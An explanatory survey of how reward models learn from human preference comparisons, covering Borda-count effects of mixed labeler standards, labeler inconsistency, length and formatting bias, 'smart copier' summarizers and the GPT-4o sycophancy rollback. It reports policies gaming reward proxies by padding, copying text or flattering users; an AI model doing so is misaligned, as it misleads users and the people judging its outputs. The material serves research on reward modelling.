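Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when a reward model learns from people who answer by different standards. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a labeler's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity, the quality they were judging by or a passing mood.

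A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity named after a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a labeler prefers it to the alternatives.

The reason is visible in the loss from the first section. If labelers compare every pair of responses equally often, the loss is lowest when, for each response a,

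sum over all responses c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over all responses c of P(a over c).

The left side adds up the reward model's predicted chances that response a wins against each response, and the right side adds up the actual chances. Comparing a response with itself contributes one half to each side. The left side grows with r(a), so a response with a larger total on the right must have a higher score. Dividing the total on the right by the number of responses gives the Borda count.

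In the microwave example, suppose 60% of labelers read "better" as more helpful and 40% read it as safer. For each reading, the table gives every response a utility, a number for how good it is.

| Response | Helpful reading (60%) | Safe reading (40%) | Average chance of winning | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 1 | −10 | 0.6 | −3.4 |
| B, cautious answer | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
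| C, refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A beats each of the others with 60% of labelers, so its average chance of winning is 0.6. B loses to A but beats C with the same 60%, so its average is (0.4 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.5. C beats the others only with the safety-minded 40%, so its average is 0.4. Counting self-comparisons, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, changes these figures to 0.57, 0.5 and 0.43 but not their order. The reward model therefore ranks A first.

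Averaging the utilities puts B first and A far behind, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4. The two methods give different rankings because comparisons don't record how strong a preference is. The labels show that safety-minded labelers rank A last, but not that they consider it dangerous. If A's utility under the safe reading were −0.1 instead of −10, averaging would also put A first, at 0.56, and every label would be the same.

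The best-fitting scores in this example are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. These scores imply that A beats B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time, but the true figure is 60% for both. The log-odds rule holds only approximately because a single score per response cannot reproduce all three splits. The differences between the scores are small, but if a policy started out giving each response equally often and was trained on these scores with a weak penalty (β = 0.1), it would end up giving A about 93% of the time.

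No method of processing the comparisons can always identify the response with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses. Every labeler gives the first a utility of 0. Half give the second +3 and half give it −1, so its average is +1. If those utilities are instead +1 and −3, the average is −1, but labelers still split evenly between the two responses. The comparison data are identical in both cases, so any method must get at least one of them wrong.

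Developers could ask for ratings instead. A model fitted to numerical ratings by minimizing squared error does learn the average. But this assumes that people use the numbers in the same way, and it gives people with extreme views a lot of influence. In the example, a minority's −10 decides the outcome. That seems right if the capacitor could kill the user, but not if some labelers gave −10 to anything they disliked. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

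Differences between labelers don't always distort the ranking. If each person's utilities depart from the average at random, independently and in much the same way for every response, the Borda order matches the order of average utility. Differences can distort the ranking when labelers' readings of "better overall" matter far more for some responses than for others, such as when one response is risky.

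Under the Borda count, the winner can also change when labelers see a different set of responses. The microwave example could include a vague reply, D, that is worse than B under both readings. Helpfulness-minded labelers still prefer D to the refusal, and safety-minded ones prefer it to the full answer. Because every labeler prefers B to D, adding D raises B's average chance of winning to 0.67. A's stays at 0.6, because only 60% of labelers prefer A to D. The reward model now ranks B first, even though no labeler has changed their mind about A or B. Developers choose which responses to sample, so they influence the ranking even when they leave it entirely to labelers to weigh helpfulness against safety.

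Labelers can also gain by answering dishonestly, as voting theorists have long known about the Borda count. With the original three responses, suppose the safety-minded labelers pretend to prefer B to C, the refusal. B then beats C every time, its average rises to 0.7, and it overtakes A. These labelers have given up their favorite response to avoid A, the one they like least. Paid labelers would need to know a good deal about the training process to do this deliberately, so the risk is probably greater when the feedback comes from users with a stake in the result.

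### Mixed standards in trained reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. To keep the prompts from revealing which question labelers had answered, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the other question. The result is a rough stand-in for a single vague question that some labelers read as "more helpful" and others as "safer".

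They then trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together. They tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. For each jailbreak, they paired a harmful response with a safe one. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with people about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
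|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both kinds of label kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but it scored the harmful response higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. No one had asked the labelers for this compromise, which came from mixing two standards that the reward model couldn't distinguish.

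This is a useful demonstration but not a precise test of the theorem, since many ways of combining the two standards would give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%. The researchers tested the Borda count more directly in a small simulation with known utilities, where the learned scores followed it closely. They trained no policies, so the percentages above describe reward scores, not a chatbot's behavior. When GPT-3.5 answered the same question, it matched the human labels only 63% of the time, which is similar to the agreement Anthropic found between its researchers and its crowdworkers.

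Comparisons can't reveal average utility, but they can contain clues that people are using different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A response should receive a wide range if some labels count strongly for it and others count against it. When the researchers ranked responses by the low end of the range, their best version scored the harmful response higher for 13.4% of the jailbreaks, about half the rate of the ordinary model. Agreement on helpfulness fell by only two points, to 66.2%.

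Ordinary reward models appear to miss these clues almost entirely. If labelers split evenly on a pair of responses, a reward model should give the two nearly equal scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the gap between scores could identify pairs on which people strongly disagreed. On a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection, Bradley–Terry reward models achieved between 0.44 and 0.49.

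Training on every individual answer made almost no difference, so the usual practice of keeping only the majority's answer, which records a three-to-one split as unanimous, explains little of the result. Reward models built to predict the spread of answers did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, so the text contains some information about which pairs divide people, but evidently not much.

This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that reward scores matched labelers' choices well on average. Suppose a reward model predicts that 75% of labelers will prefer the first response in each of 100 pairs. If all labelers prefer the first response in 50 of the pairs and split evenly on the other 50, the prediction matches the overall average but is wrong for each individual pair.

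### Whether a label expresses a preference

Both studies treat a label as evidence of something the labeler wants or values. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, drawing on survey research from the 1960s onward. That research found that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, sometimes almost at random when asked again months later. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

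The researchers looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

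These cases show that such labels exist, but not that they are common. The researchers chose the cases for their inconsistency, and classified them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The researchers estimate that people in PRISM score similar exchanges inconsistently 20% to 55% of the time, depending on which pairs of exchanges they count. The clearest non-attitudes concern greetings, where a wrong label does little damage.

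The researchers next examined the PluriHarms ratings. One participant rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 out of 100 for harm, and a differently worded version of much the same request at 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

They measured each labeler's consistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied in random selections of that person's ratings. More consistent labelers rated content about 13 points more harmful on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent labelers changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

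That figure applies to small groups of labelers. In a simulation described in the appendix, which used panels of five, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of labelers and for 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. With five people, chance alone can change a close verdict. Consistency may also be partly a by-product of strictness, since someone who rates every prompt in a theme near 100 has little room to vary. Still, the result shows that filtering by consistency can change the standard reflected in the labels, so it isn't a neutral way to clean data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

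They also ran a wording study with 15 participants and two pairs of equivalent prompts about reverse-engineering software and similar subjects. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Two participants, about 13%, changed a rating by 15 points or more. It is hard to see how the average could move so far if so few individuals did. The study also varied the prompts being judged, not the question labelers answered. The driving-game experiments provide better evidence about labeling instructions, though their groups were also small.

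Most of this evidence comes from ratings of single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses may be easier. They also accept that many people have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn. Their argument applies most strongly to contested questions of value, where labelers asked for an overall verdict have considerable freedom to base it on a different consideration each time.

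### What labelers are there to do

Whether this freedom is a fault depends on why the developer is asking labelers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles labelers might have. Under "extension", they apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, and the developer can overrule them. Under "evidence", they provide information the developer lacks, either about facts or about what a community believes. Under "authority", they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, and their decision carries weight even if the developer disagrees.

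Each role calls for a different question and a different response to disagreement.

| Role | A question that fits | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | As error, checked against the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | As a sign that some labelers are mistaken |
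| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | As information, recorded as a percentage |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | As expected, and settled by a fair procedure |

If labelers are extending the developer's judgment, asking only which response is better overall is a mistake. In the microwave example, the developer has a view about how to trade completeness against safety, but labelers can't learn it from the question. A 60–40 split then means that many of them guessed that view wrong. OpenAI largely used labelers this way for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favored labelers who agreed with them.

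An overall verdict is a poor way to find out whether an answer is true, because it mixes accuracy with everything else. A developer who wants to know what a community thinks needs to see how opinion is divided, so it should recruit a representative sample and keep the percentages instead of recording the majority's choice as if everyone had agreed.

On the authority view, labelers decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and detailed priorities from the developer would take that decision away from them. However, Coyne argues that labelers have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to respect their decisions. Contractors whom a company has screened for agreement with its own researchers don't qualify. He also warns that a developer could present its labelers as independent judges while keeping control of the result, and so appear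 less responsible for any harm than it is.

Real projects often mix these roles. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classifies as evidence, but it also discussed difficult cases with them in a shared channel. OpenAI told labelers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves unclear whether labelers should apply company policy, community standards or their own convictions. He suggests this confusion may partly explain why labelers often agree so little. The explanation is plausible, but he offers no experiment to test it.

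Coyne recommends collecting labels for each dimension separately, as the Safe RLHF project did, and choosing the labelers' role for each. The developer could decide tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge factual accuracy, and a sample of the community could judge offensiveness. As Coyne acknowledges, somebody still has to decide how to weigh the dimensions when they conflict, and that person also acts in one of the three roles.

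### The case for an overall question

A good argument for letting labelers do the weighing is that people can often recognize quality they can't define. A developer would struggle to list everything that makes a joke funny or a letter of condolence kind, but labelers can compare two attempts without a list. Anthropic's researchers, in a phrase Coyne quotes, described human feedback as useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". A fixed list gives no weight to anything its designers forgot, and the designers, not the labelers, choose the weights for everything else.

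Fixed weights also don't suit every task, which is why OpenAI's evaluation instructions include an exception for high-stakes ones. A sensible labeler adjusts the weights without being told.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) provides some evidence that overall comparisons work well. The researchers deliberately varied the quality of outputs and checked whether people could detect the differences. People did this better with simple comparisons than with expert-written rubrics (lists of criteria for grading each output). Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for rubrics. Participants chose the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time.

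But the researchers estimate that about 66% of that advantage over chance, or roughly 11 of the 17 points, was associated with length. Longer outputs may really have been better, but participants may also have used length as a shortcut, and we can't tell from their overall verdicts. The result therefore supports comparisons as a fast way to find the better output, but it is weaker evidence that they capture subtle qualities missing from a rubric.

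When the subject is narrow, judgments on a list of separate dimensions can come close to predicting an overall verdict. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which describes a system that evaluates speech, asked people to compare recordings on five dimensions and overall. A formula that could weight the five dimensions differently predicted the majority's overall choice 92.1% of the time, but it did no better than weighting them equally.

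This suggests the five dimensions covered most of what people cared about. However, the researchers excluded comparisons without a clear majority, where differences in how people weigh the dimensions would matter most. An overall impression can also color a person's judgments on individual dimensions, making the overall and individual judgments look more closely related than they are. The researchers don't claim the list is complete or that people choose by adding up five judgments.

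Their design suggests a practical compromise, which is to collect an overall verdict along with a separate judgment on each criterion. The developer can then estimate how much weight labelers gave each criterion and compare that with the weights it wanted. Where the separate judgments fail to predict the verdict, the developer can ask labelers what the list of criteria left out.

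## What reward models learn that labelers were not asked to prefer

Since a comparison doesn't record why a labeler chose a response, a reward model can learn preferences that no developer asked labelers to apply. Length is the best-documented example, but similar problems have appeared with formatting, copied text and flattery.

### How an unrequested feature enters the score

A very simple reward model is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose it measures two features of a response and scores it as

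r = a × accuracy + b × length.

Training looks for the weights a and b that make the labelers' choices most probable. For one comparison, the slope of the loss with respect to b is

−(1 − σ(Δ)) × (length of chosen response − length of rejected response),

where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If both weights start at zero, σ(Δ) is one half. If the chosen responses are 20 words longer on average, the average slope is −10, and training raises b. It does so whether or not the labeling instructions mention length.

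Training keeps b, the weight on length, above zero only if length helps predict the labelers' choices that accuracy leaves unexplained. Training settles where (1 − σ(Δ)) × the length difference averages zero, at which point length can't improve the predictions any further. If labelers cared only about accuracy and the reward model could measure it perfectly, b would end up near zero, even if accurate responses tended to be longer. But a neural network can detect length far more easily than it can check facts. Length then stands in for the accuracy that the network fails to detect, so a long response gets some extra reward even when it is wrong.

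Even a slight tilt toward longer responses in the labels can matter. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the preferred response was the longer one 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three datasets. By the log-odds rule, a reward model based only on which response was longer would score that response 0.23, 0.39 or 0.54 points higher. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), policy training on a 0.39-point advantage can raise how often a policy gives the longer response from 50% to 98%.

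### Length in summaries and answers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues ran into the problem at OpenAI while training models to summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Their labeling instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, with more weight on those nearer the top, and "concise" came fifth. The researchers had also tried to limit the effect of length by using only posts whose human-written summary contained 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

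The trained policy still learned to write longer summaries. Labelers preferred its output to the human-written summaries about 70% of the time, and controlling for length lowered this to about 65%. Length explained only about a third of the largest model's advantage over a same-size model trained just to imitate human summaries.

A separate test found that people had a slight bias against improvements that shortened a summary, and that the reward model's bias was much stronger. The researchers had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then measured how often other people and the reward model preferred the edited version. Across all edits, people preferred it 84.1% of the time and the largest reward model tested preferred it 82.8% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, those rates fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model.

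Singhal and colleagues studied what happens when a policy trains against such scores, using three datasets and language models with 7 billion parameters. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack takes its preferences from votes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. RLCD has no human labels. Its creators prompted a model to write better responses and worse ones (for example, by asking for unhelpful responses), and recorded the better kind as preferred.

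To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges. Within each group, they compared the average reward before and after policy training, then averaged the differences across groups. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if the policy had not written longer responses.

| Dataset | Average length, before → after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
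|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27.2% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is less precise than it looks, because training made the policy's responses so much longer that few length groups contained many responses from both before and after. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15.1%, so length was still responsible for most of the gain. Stack's figure may be higher partly because its starting model already wrote answers close to the length limit.

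The researchers then discarded the learned reward model and rewarded length alone. With L as a target length, the reward was

1 − |length ÷ L − 1|,

which is highest when the response has exactly L tokens. AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The figures for policies trained on the learned reward models were 58%, 58% and 63%.

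AI judges may favor long responses themselves, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the starting model was longer than what the length-trained policy wrote (141 tokens against 118), but it won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting discouraged repetitive padding, so the easiest way to write more was to be more descriptive. A crude reward can evidently produce some real improvement, but reward models trained on thousands of comparisons did hardly any better.

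### Verbosity and formatting in newer datasets

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured which traits people favor in three widely used collections of human feedback: Chatbot Arena, MultiPref and PRISM. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare two chatbots and vote for the response they prefer.

For each pair of responses, an AI annotator picks the one that shows a trait more strongly, such as being more verbose. The researchers then check how often people chose that response. Because people would agree with the annotator half the time by chance, they calculate

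κ = 2 × (share of pairs on which the choices agree) − 1

strength = κ × relevance,

where relevance is the share of pairs in which one response clearly shows the trait more. Suppose one response is clearly more verbose in 80% of pairs, and people choose it in 60% of those. Then κ is 0.2 and the strength is 0.16. A strength of zero means that the trait tells us nothing about people's choices, and a negative one means that people tend to reject it.

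| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref: experts | MultiPref: non-experts | MultiPref: AI labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

Relevance can't exceed 1, so a strength of 0.37 means that non-experts chose the more verbose response in at least 68% of pairs with a clear difference. PRISM, which focuses on controversial subjects, showed similar preferences for verbose and confident responses, and also for more polite and less casual language.

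On Chatbot Arena, structured formatting and verbosity had higher strengths than factual correctness (0.11). This doesn't mean that voters cared more about layout than about truth, because both responses may be correct in many pairs, which lowers the relevance of correctness and therefore its strength. The AI annotator could also have missed factual errors, which are harder to detect than a bulleted list.

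Developers who want votes have a reason to notice such preferences. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model while an experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts. The Arena version was more verbose in almost every pair (a strength of 0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96), and had a more enthusiastic tone (0.95). The comparison doesn't show how or why Meta produced these differences.

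Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied such preferences in reward models using PRISM and Community, another dataset of conversations. They trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each comparison appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five, so they could compare how well the model predicted it with and without training on it.

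The reward models relied heavily on length and complexity when judging comparisons they hadn't been trained on. They tended to predict the labeler's choice well when it was the longer or more complex response, and badly when it was the simpler one. Training on those exceptions improved the predictions, but mostly because the models memorized them. Similarly, the models readily learned to score a response higher for doing what the user asked, but had to memorize the cases where people preferred a refusal.

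The strongest influence in PRISM was which of 21 language models had written the response. The reward model did not receive this information, but each language model has a recognizable style, and people liked some styles more than others. A reward model can apparently learn the style of a popular model and reward it even where the content is poor. Verhoeven and colleagues describe these results as associations, not proof of what caused each score. Most of the experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters, but a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

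### Whether asking for concise answers works

If labels favor long responses, a developer could simply tell labelers to prefer short ones. The evidence that this works is surprisingly thin.

Guidance on length varies widely between datasets. Voters on StackExchange and Chatbot Arena apply whatever standard they like. OpenAI told labelers evaluating InstructGPT to count excessive length against helpfulness, and its earlier summarization instructions listed concision as a separate quality. Findeis and colleagues examined people's choices in the three newer datasets and point out that these choices can favor a trait even if annotators never meant to encourage it. They did not compare the instructions behind the choices, so their figures can't show whether labelers who favored verbose responses were following guidance or ignoring it.

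The summarization project is the clearest case of labelers being told to value brevity, yet both its policy and its reward model favored length. Labelers who followed the instructions faithfully might still often have chosen the longer summary, because concision ranked below essence, clarity, accuracy and purpose, and a longer summary can convey more of the original post. Without a second group whose instructions left out concision, we can't tell what difference including it made.

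A different instruction seems to have worked better in a later project. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked labelers to judge each summary relative to its length. If one summary had 100 tokens and another had 200, labelers were to imagine that these were the writers' length limits and choose the summary that made better use of its limit. The researchers found that length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality.

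This is encouraging, but the budget instruction told labelers to disregard length rather than prefer brevity. The project also capped summaries at 128 to 384 tokens depending on the stage, which limited how far lengths could diverge. The researchers did not compare the instruction with an ordinary one. No study described here shows that telling labelers to prefer concise responses produces a reward model that prefers them too. The budget instruction does sensibly tell labelers exactly how to trade length against content, which a bare request for concision does not.

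### Copying as a shortcut to accuracy

Labelers can also follow an instruction in a way that teaches the model the wrong thing. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human comparisons for each. The resulting models, which the researchers called "smart copiers", mostly copied whole sentences from the source but learned to skip irrelevant opening text.

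The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copying a sentence from the source is an easy way to be accurate, so a policy that copied avoided the penalty. The researchers also found that some labelers checked for copying to confirm quickly that a summary was accurate. Checking a paraphrase takes longer because the labeler has to compare its meaning with the source.

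A reward model trained on these choices could predict them well by scoring copied text highly. Labelers preferred the copying models to human-written summaries, though not to a simple program that copied the first three sentences of each article. More evaluation by the same labelers would not have exposed the problem, since they would have used the same shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues recognized this and published samples so that readers could judge the summaries.

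Labelers also often disagreed with researchers. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with labelers only 46% of the time. Random choice would give 25%. The 2020 summarization project was partly a response to this gap. Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers with detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

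The new models did not simply copy, which suggests that closer supervision helped. But the researchers also used larger models and changed the training method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better instructions.

### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too much. The people giving feedback had no labeling instructions.

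In a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained what had happened. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable responses.

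A user who clicks thumbs-up might mean that the answer is correct, that it is funny, or that it was nice to hear. ChatGPT gave users no criterion for choosing among these. Users also see only one response, without the alternative that might reveal it as flattery in an ordinary comparison. If people click thumbs-up more often when a model praises their ideas, training on the clicks will favor praise, and the policy can praise ideas whether or not they are good.

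This explanation fits the mechanism well, but it is the company's own diagnosis of several simultaneous changes, and we don't know how much the buttons contributed. Human feedback does not always teach a strong preference for flattery. In the reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues studied, measures of flattery contributed very little to performance on either PRISM or Community. Findeis and colleagues treat the GPT-4o rollback as a reason to measure such traits directly. They also mention a 2026 case in which OpenAI attributed its models' constant references to goblins to flawed personality training.

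### Intended and accidental lessons in one dataset

Researchers happened to notice length, copying and flattery. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) tried to examine many features together, dividing them into "targets", which a dataset is meant to teach, and "spoilers", which a reward model learns by accident.

They applied the method to 160,800 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. An AI labeler marked each response for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two targets, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then fitted the formula

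reward = a constant for the prompt + the sum of β × (1 if the response has the feature, otherwise 0)

across all features. Here each β is a feature's effect on the score, with the other features held fixed, and has nothing to do with the β that sets the penalty in policy training. Revel and colleagues call it the "feature imprint".

Adding the Anthropic data to the training of an open-source reward model raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, so the model had clearly learned to favor harmlessness, as intended. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Eloquence still raised the score, but the model had favored it even more before seeing these comparisons. A spoiler such as eloquence therefore need not come from the latest set of labels.

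To test one spoiler, tone, more directly, the researchers had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of the pairs before the rewriting and 71% after. The odds of disagreement rose by about 12 or 13% when the rewriting made either the chosen response less positive or the rejected one more positive. The effect is small, but it is better evidence that the reward model is sensitive to tone than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the text themselves.

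Revel and colleagues also report a 26% rate of "alignment resistance", the share of all pairs in which the final reward model gives the higher score to the response people rejected. The paper's abstract ties this figure to pairs on which the AI labeler disagreed with people, but the definition and results cover the whole dataset. The rate was 43% before training on the Anthropic data. In 8% of pairs, the model agreed with people before that training but not after.

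The 26% is not the share of preferences that spoilers corrupted, because some of the disagreement probably reflects careless or arbitrary human choices, which a good reward model should not reproduce. The AI labeler reported no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, and the researchers often found the two responses hard to tell apart. In pairs where both versions of the reward model disagreed with people, the AI labeler agreed with the people only 34% of the time. The AI labels have weaknesses too, since different language models sometimes assigned different features to the same response.

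### Whether people really prefer these features

One could reasonably object that many of these supposed errors are human preferences that developers forgot to mention. People may choose longer responses because they contain more useful information. On this view, a reward model that favors length has correctly learned what people prefer, and only the instructions were incomplete.

There is good evidence for part of this. When Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to rate summaries on separate qualities, the feedback-trained models improved most on coverage of the important information, which extra length should improve. MultiPref's experts also favored verbose responses, and two separately sampled sets of expert labels gave almost the same result, so the preference is unlikely to be an accident of one group's labeling.

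But the objection can't explain why reward models favor length more than people do. With the shortening edits, the gap was almost 14 percentage points. In WebGPT, people chose the longer response only 55.7% of the time, yet length became one of the main things the reward model measured. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72.

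The training process helps explain why reward models favor longer responses. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores of the two responses in each comparison during training. The gap stayed close to zero for most comparisons, so the reward models had learned little from them. The few with large gaps mostly followed the rule that longer is better. When a model was confidently wrong, it had usually favored a longer response that the labeler had rejected.

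The length people prefer also depends on the request, and they often disagree about it, as the studies of divided labels found. Someone who likes a detailed explanation of a tax rule may want one sentence when asking the time. Verhoeven and colleagues' results suggest that reward models learn the general tendency much better than the exceptions. The copying summarizer raises a different problem. Labelers did choose copied text, but they wanted accuracy and copying was a convenient sign of it, so a policy can learn to produce that sign without being accurate.

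Non-experts in MultiPref favored verbosity somewhat more than experts did, and the AI labeler favored it most. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI labelers may rely more on rules of thumb. The differences are small, though, and experts might simply have different tastes. It seems likely that people moderately prefer detail, that some of them use length as a shortcut, and that reward-model training exaggerates both tendencies.

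### Correcting for length

If part of the preference for length is legitimate, a correction should remove only the excess, which is harder than removing the whole effect. Singhal and colleagues tried corrections to both policy training and the reward model.

The corrections to policy training were a larger penalty for drifting from the starting model, a penalty on length, a rescaled reward, and the removal of very long responses from training. Most shortened responses compared with standard training. But every policy that trained successfully still wrote longer responses than its starting model, and AI judges never preferred a corrected policy to the standard one. The length penalty worked on only one of the three datasets. On the other two, the reward did not rise during training, which suggests that the policy had few ways to raise it besides writing longer responses.

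Changing the reward model's training data had more varied effects. One method, balancing, removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. Another kept the original comparisons and added new ones in which a response to the prompt beat a response written for a different prompt. The added comparisons were not designed to target length, but they favor scoring responses by their content. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with held-out preferences and the correlation between length and reward.

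| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched responses added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack. Agreement also fell, but some of the loss was to be expected, because the held-out preferences favored longer responses and the new reward model no longer did. On WebGPT, though, agreement dropped almost to chance, so the model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, even though the training data no longer favored longer responses overall. Adding mismatched responses lowered the correlation on all three datasets without reducing agreement.

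Balancing the Stack data gave the best result. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and AI judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. The extra length of the standard answers was evidently unnecessary on Stack. On RLCD, however, the policies trained with balanced data and with mismatched responses each won only 44% of the time.

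Newer training methods repeatedly generate responses, judge them and retrain the model, so a small bias has more chances to grow. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found that a model's mix of favored features drifted further from the original human preferences with each round. To counter this, they used a language model to infer which features, such as clarity or conciseness, lay behind the human choices. In later rounds, they assigned features to new prompts in the original proportions and told the model which ones to apply.

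The method reduced the growth in length, although the researchers had not designed it to do so. It also keeps a minority preference for conciseness in the training data, whereas an ordinary reward would gradually remove that preference. But it still relies on a language model's guess about why each labeler made a choice. Verhoeven and colleagues (2026) consider the exaggeration of simple features such as length an open problem, despite many attempts to correct it.

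## Labels and reward models for one dimension at a time

Developers can ask labelers about each dimension separately and train a reward model, or one output of a reward model, on each set of answers. This avoids some of the guesswork in correcting for length, where developers try to infer after labeling which quality made a labeler choose one response over another. Meta, NVIDIA, DeepSeek and a group at Peking University have done this since 2023, with quite different labeling questions. Their results are good evidence for separating helpfulness from safety, but weaker evidence for dividing helpfulness into smaller parts.

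### Llama 2: two collections and two reward models

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons to train the chat versions of its Llama 2 language models. A labeler wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and chose one. Labelers could not record a tie, but they rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better.

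Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines. For helpfulness, labelers judged how well a response did what the user asked. For safety, Meta told them to focus on adversarial prompts, which try to provoke an unsafe response. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could win a helpfulness comparison but would break the safety guidelines.

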